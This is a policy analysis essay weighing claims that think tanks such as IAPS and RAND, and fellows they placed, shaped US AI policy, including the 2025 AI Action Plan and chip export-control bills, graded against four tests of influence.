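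Cruz also cited a news report that Dustin Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows in AI posts at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. He concluded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". This goes further than his evidence. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but that does not make his funding the company's, and Cruz's own letter describes the organisations lending staff to the government as nonprofits, universities and similar bodies.

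Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no laws or ethics rules and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that President Trump had also used the act to hire AI experts.

That is a good answer to the suggestion that a donor or think tank gave Buchanan orders, but not to the concern that donors can affect who is available to hire. Matheny knew Buchanan through a center that Open Philanthropy funded, and he would have been less likely to meet an equally able researcher whose work no foundation had funded. Still, it would be odd to bar someone from government because a foundation had supported their research, and publishing the loans would deal with much of the problem.

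The hire probably mattered. The Examiner cited Semafor's description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's effort to restrict chip exports to China. This is fairly strong evidence of influence through people, because it links a named person and a documented hire to a specific policy.

### RAND's alumni in federal posts

RAND's claim about its alumni includes none of those details. RAND listed alumni at the National Security Council and the Departments of Commerce and Defense, among other bodies, in a 2025 advert for salaried researchers, so "alumni" could mean former researchers, former fellows or both.

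RAND does not appear to have publicly linked any named former AI fellow to a post at the National Security Council or the Commerce Department, and the careers that are public don't settle whether any former fellow has held one. Matheny and Jeff Alstott both worked at the White House before joining RAND, so neither is an example of RAND training someone who then went into government. Michael Aird and Ashley Lin were RAND fellows, but the public biographies mentioned earlier list no post at either body for them.

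The 2024 IAPS fellows show why it matters whether a fellow first worked in government before or after the fellowship. According to IAPS, Christopher Covino worked at the US cybersecurity agency after the fellowship, but he had already been a contractor there. Christian Chung, a former government analyst, went on to RAND's fellowship. If Chung later returned to government, both think tanks could truthfully list a federal agency among their alumni's employers, though neither would have started Chung's government career.

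Some people may also be counted twice. If a Horizon fellow moved from RAND to a federal agency, RAND could count that person as an alumnus and Horizon could count them as a placement. The three executive bodies in RAND's advert are the same three where Cruz said Moskovitz-funded fellows worked, but they are obvious destinations for anyone in this field, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

RAND could settle most of this by publishing each person's name, position at the center, dates and next job. People in sensitive posts might reasonably object to being listed, but RAND could still publish separate totals for fellows and staff. Until it does, the claim is believable for the center as a whole but unverified for the fellowship.

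### Four tests for a claim of influence

Outsiders can check IAPS's claims more thoroughly, because they can read both its proposals and the government's texts. Four questions are useful:

1. Did IAPS make the proposal first?
2. Does the official text share distinctive wording or details with it?
3. Did other people propose the same thing?
4. Has an official confirmed that IAPS made a difference?

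A proposal must predate a policy to have influenced it, but this alone is weak evidence of influence because officials may never have read the proposal. Shared distinctive details, such as an unusual threshold or an odd combination of agencies, are better evidence because they are unlikely to be coincidental. Similar proposals from others make any one organisation's contribution less certain but don't rule it out, since officials often act only after hearing the same idea from several sources.

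Confirmation from an official who worked on the text would be the best evidence of influence, but its absence is weak evidence against influence because officials rarely publish a list of whose advice they took. In its submission on the AI Action Plan, IAPS told the government that it could reuse the contents "without attribution".

### IAPS's submission and the AI Action Plan

In its review of 2025, IAPS claimed some credit for the administration's AI Action Plan, writing that the plan's passages on location verification and research priorities reflected IAPS recommendations. It had sent those recommendations to the White House science office on 14 March 2025 in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), and the administration published the plan on 23 July. The table compares the response with the plan's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

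| Subject | IAPS, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks on chips | A feasibility study of checks based on signal delay, through NIST | Commerce, the White House science office and the National Security Council to explore new and existing location features |
| Chip registry | A pilot database at the Bureau of Industry and Security | Not included |
| Intelligence on smuggling | Intelligence agencies to help the bureau map smuggling networks | Commerce to work with intelligence officials on enforcement and watch for countries where chips go astray |
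| Whistleblowers | A program funded by penalties on violators | Not included |
| National research plan | A list of critical AI security technologies | Priority for interpretability, control and robustness |
| Testing AI models | Research on better evaluation methods | Support for the science of measuring and evaluating models |

Both texts recommend that the government investigate the existing idea of location verification with help from industry, without yet making it compulsory. But the plan leaves out the most distinctive part of IAPS's proposal, which was to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a message. It also leaves out the registry that IAPS suggested.

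IAPS had recommended location checks in April 2024, well before the plan, but it was not the only group to do so. Its submission also cites a January 2024 report from the think tank CNAS that Onni Aarne of IAPS co-wrote. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips end up. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's backers, told Reuters that the plan's policy "aligns closely" with it (TimesLIVE, 2025). White House staff could therefore have got the idea from Congress, CNAS, IAPS or more than one of them.

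The two texts are at least as close on the role of intelligence agencies, which IAPS did not mention when it claimed influence. Under both, the agencies would help the Commerce Department find out where smugglers divert chips. This is an obvious remedy for an enforcement bureau with few staff, so the match doesn't show that officials were following IAPS.

Shared phrases can also suggest a connection between documents where there is none. IAPS proposed a federal "AI Center of Excellence" inside NIST to test AI models and develop standards. The plan also mentions "AI Centers of Excellence", but these are places around the country where companies and researchers would try out AI tools.

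The claim about research priorities is weaker. IAPS listed five areas, including hardware security, the safety of AI agents that work together, and model testing. The plan prioritizes interpretability (understanding how a model produces its answers), AI control, and robustness. None of these is a heading in IAPS's list, though the submission elsewhere recommends research on "explainability" and "adversarial resilience" at the national laboratories. The plan instead puts the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in charge of a program on its three priorities.

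The overlap between the two texts is too general to show that IAPS caused it. Both mention evaluation methods and propose using the next national research plan to set priorities, but many AI researchers wanted better evaluations, and the plan is the natural place for any research priority.

IAPS also passed on RAND's ideas by asking NIST to write standards for protecting AI models at RAND's two highest security levels. The plan called for data centers that could resist the most capable nation-state attackers, but it did not use RAND's labels. If RAND's work affected that passage, it may have done so partly through IAPS's submission, and dividing the credit between them would be nearly impossible.

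Permanent staff seem to have done most of the work behind IAPS's part in the plan. Asher Brass and Aarne published the April 2024 paper three months before the first fellows started. The March 2025 submission lists no authors, but it gives Jenny Marron, then director of policy and engagement, as the contact and cites papers by IAPS researchers. The clearest contribution from a fellow is Tao Burga's December 2024 paper with CNAS, which supported location checks. IAPS had already been recommending them for months.

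### The Chip Security Act

IAPS made a stronger claim about Congress, writing that the Chip Security Act incorporated its research on location verification. The research again came before the bill but after the CNAS report, and the Commerce Department had already asked in 2023 for technical ideas on controlling chips.

The bill resembles IAPS's proposal less than claimed. According to Newsroom America, the draft would let the government track chips through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Only the signals resemble what IAPS recommended. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 and points out that the Commerce Department would choose among the options. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted definition lists periodic audits as one acceptable method. The department could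 therefore carry out the law without using the timing method.

Representative Bill Huizenga said the bill supported the AI Action Plan and had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He did not credit IAPS, but this does not amount to denying that it had a role, because a politician promoting a bill has more reason to thank the president than a think tank.

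Foster had cited the bill when he praised the plan, and Huizenga cited the plan when he praised the bill. The bill and the plan therefore shouldn't count as two independent successes for IAPS. If its research persuaded the bill's sponsors in early 2025, the plan may simply have followed them.

Events contributed a lot to the bill's later progress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had made the effort more urgent. By July, Senate negotiators planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Sen. Banks's office.

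Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle to including the Chip Security Act in the defence bill when he gave his approval on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott then opened a televised hearing at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. On 9 December, The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that the House's final version of the bill included the Act, which was not yet law, and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

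IAPS may still have mattered. Lawmakers responding to a scandal need a proposal that is already worked out, and research on location checks had been available for more than two years by the time of the hearing. But research alone had not been enough. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful effort to remove a different chip measure from that year's defence bill.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

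IAPS also claims that the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act incorporated its research on a whistleblower program at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The March 2025 submission recommended such a program in a single sentence. The program would encourage people to report export violations and use violators' fines to cover its costs.

That funding arrangement is more specific than a general call for better enforcement, but it isn't unique to IAPS. The Securities and Exchange Commission has long paid whistleblowers with money from the penalties it collects, so a congressional office could easily have adapted that model without IAPS. The case for IAPS's influence would be much stronger if there were evidence that the sponsors saw its research before they drafted the bill, or if a sponsor said so.

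The whistleblower bill had also made less visible progress by December 2026. It was not among the three export-control bills that The Business Times listed as part of the House's final defence bill. Two of those three were the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Congress could still pass the whistleblower bill separately.

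The table grades IAPS's four claims.

| Claim | Did IAPS propose it first? | Distinctive match? | Did others propose it? | Official confirmation? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan: location verification | Before the plan, but after CNAS | No, the timing method is missing | Yes, including members of Congress | None known | Plausible contribution |
| Action Plan: research priorities | Before the plan | No | Almost certainly | None known | Weak |
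| Chip Security Act | Before the bill, but after CNAS | Partial, since signals are one option | Yes | None known | Plausible contribution |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Not established | Possibly the use of penalties | A similar program existed | None known | Unproven |

### What a change of president can reveal

The change from Biden to Trump in January 2025 was a good test of whether a think tank's influence depends on allies in one party, because Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 almost immediately. The AI Action Plan described that order as foreshadowing "an onerous regulatory regime".

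Some ideas that RAND had promoted nevertheless survived the change of administration. One was compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which Alstott had recommended and Biden's order had only encouraged through conditions on research grants. Trump's plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and would have the government enforce this instead of relying on voluntary statements. This was closer to Alstott's recommendation than Biden's policy was. RAND may not have influenced the change, since other biosecurity specialists also wanted screening.

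Chip controls also have support from both parties. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs all three export-control bills in the defence bill, and the Republican senator Jim Banks leads the AI Overwatch Act. The Trump administration has been less consistent. It dropped a Biden-era rule restricting chip exports, but its Action Plan called for stricter enforcement.

IAPS adapted to the new administration. In 2024 it had argued for a bigger role for civil society groups in AI reporting rules. In its March 2025 submission to the administration, IAPS instead stressed American competitiveness and denying technology to adversaries, and said it shared the president's vision of AI as an opportunity. It still recommended outside testing of AI models, but now presented this as a way to help companies and protect national security.

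A think tank can keep its access to a new government by recommending what that government already wants. This isn't dishonest, since advice is useless if nobody in power will read it. But the think tank's proposals will then match the resulting policies even if it changed nobody's mind, which limits what the change of president can show about its influence. The ideas that survived best also had the most supporters outside the think tanks, so it is harder to credit any one organisation with them.

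IAPS's published claims cover 2025. Neither IAPS nor RAND is publicly known to have helped write President Trump's June 2026 order on government access to frontier models.
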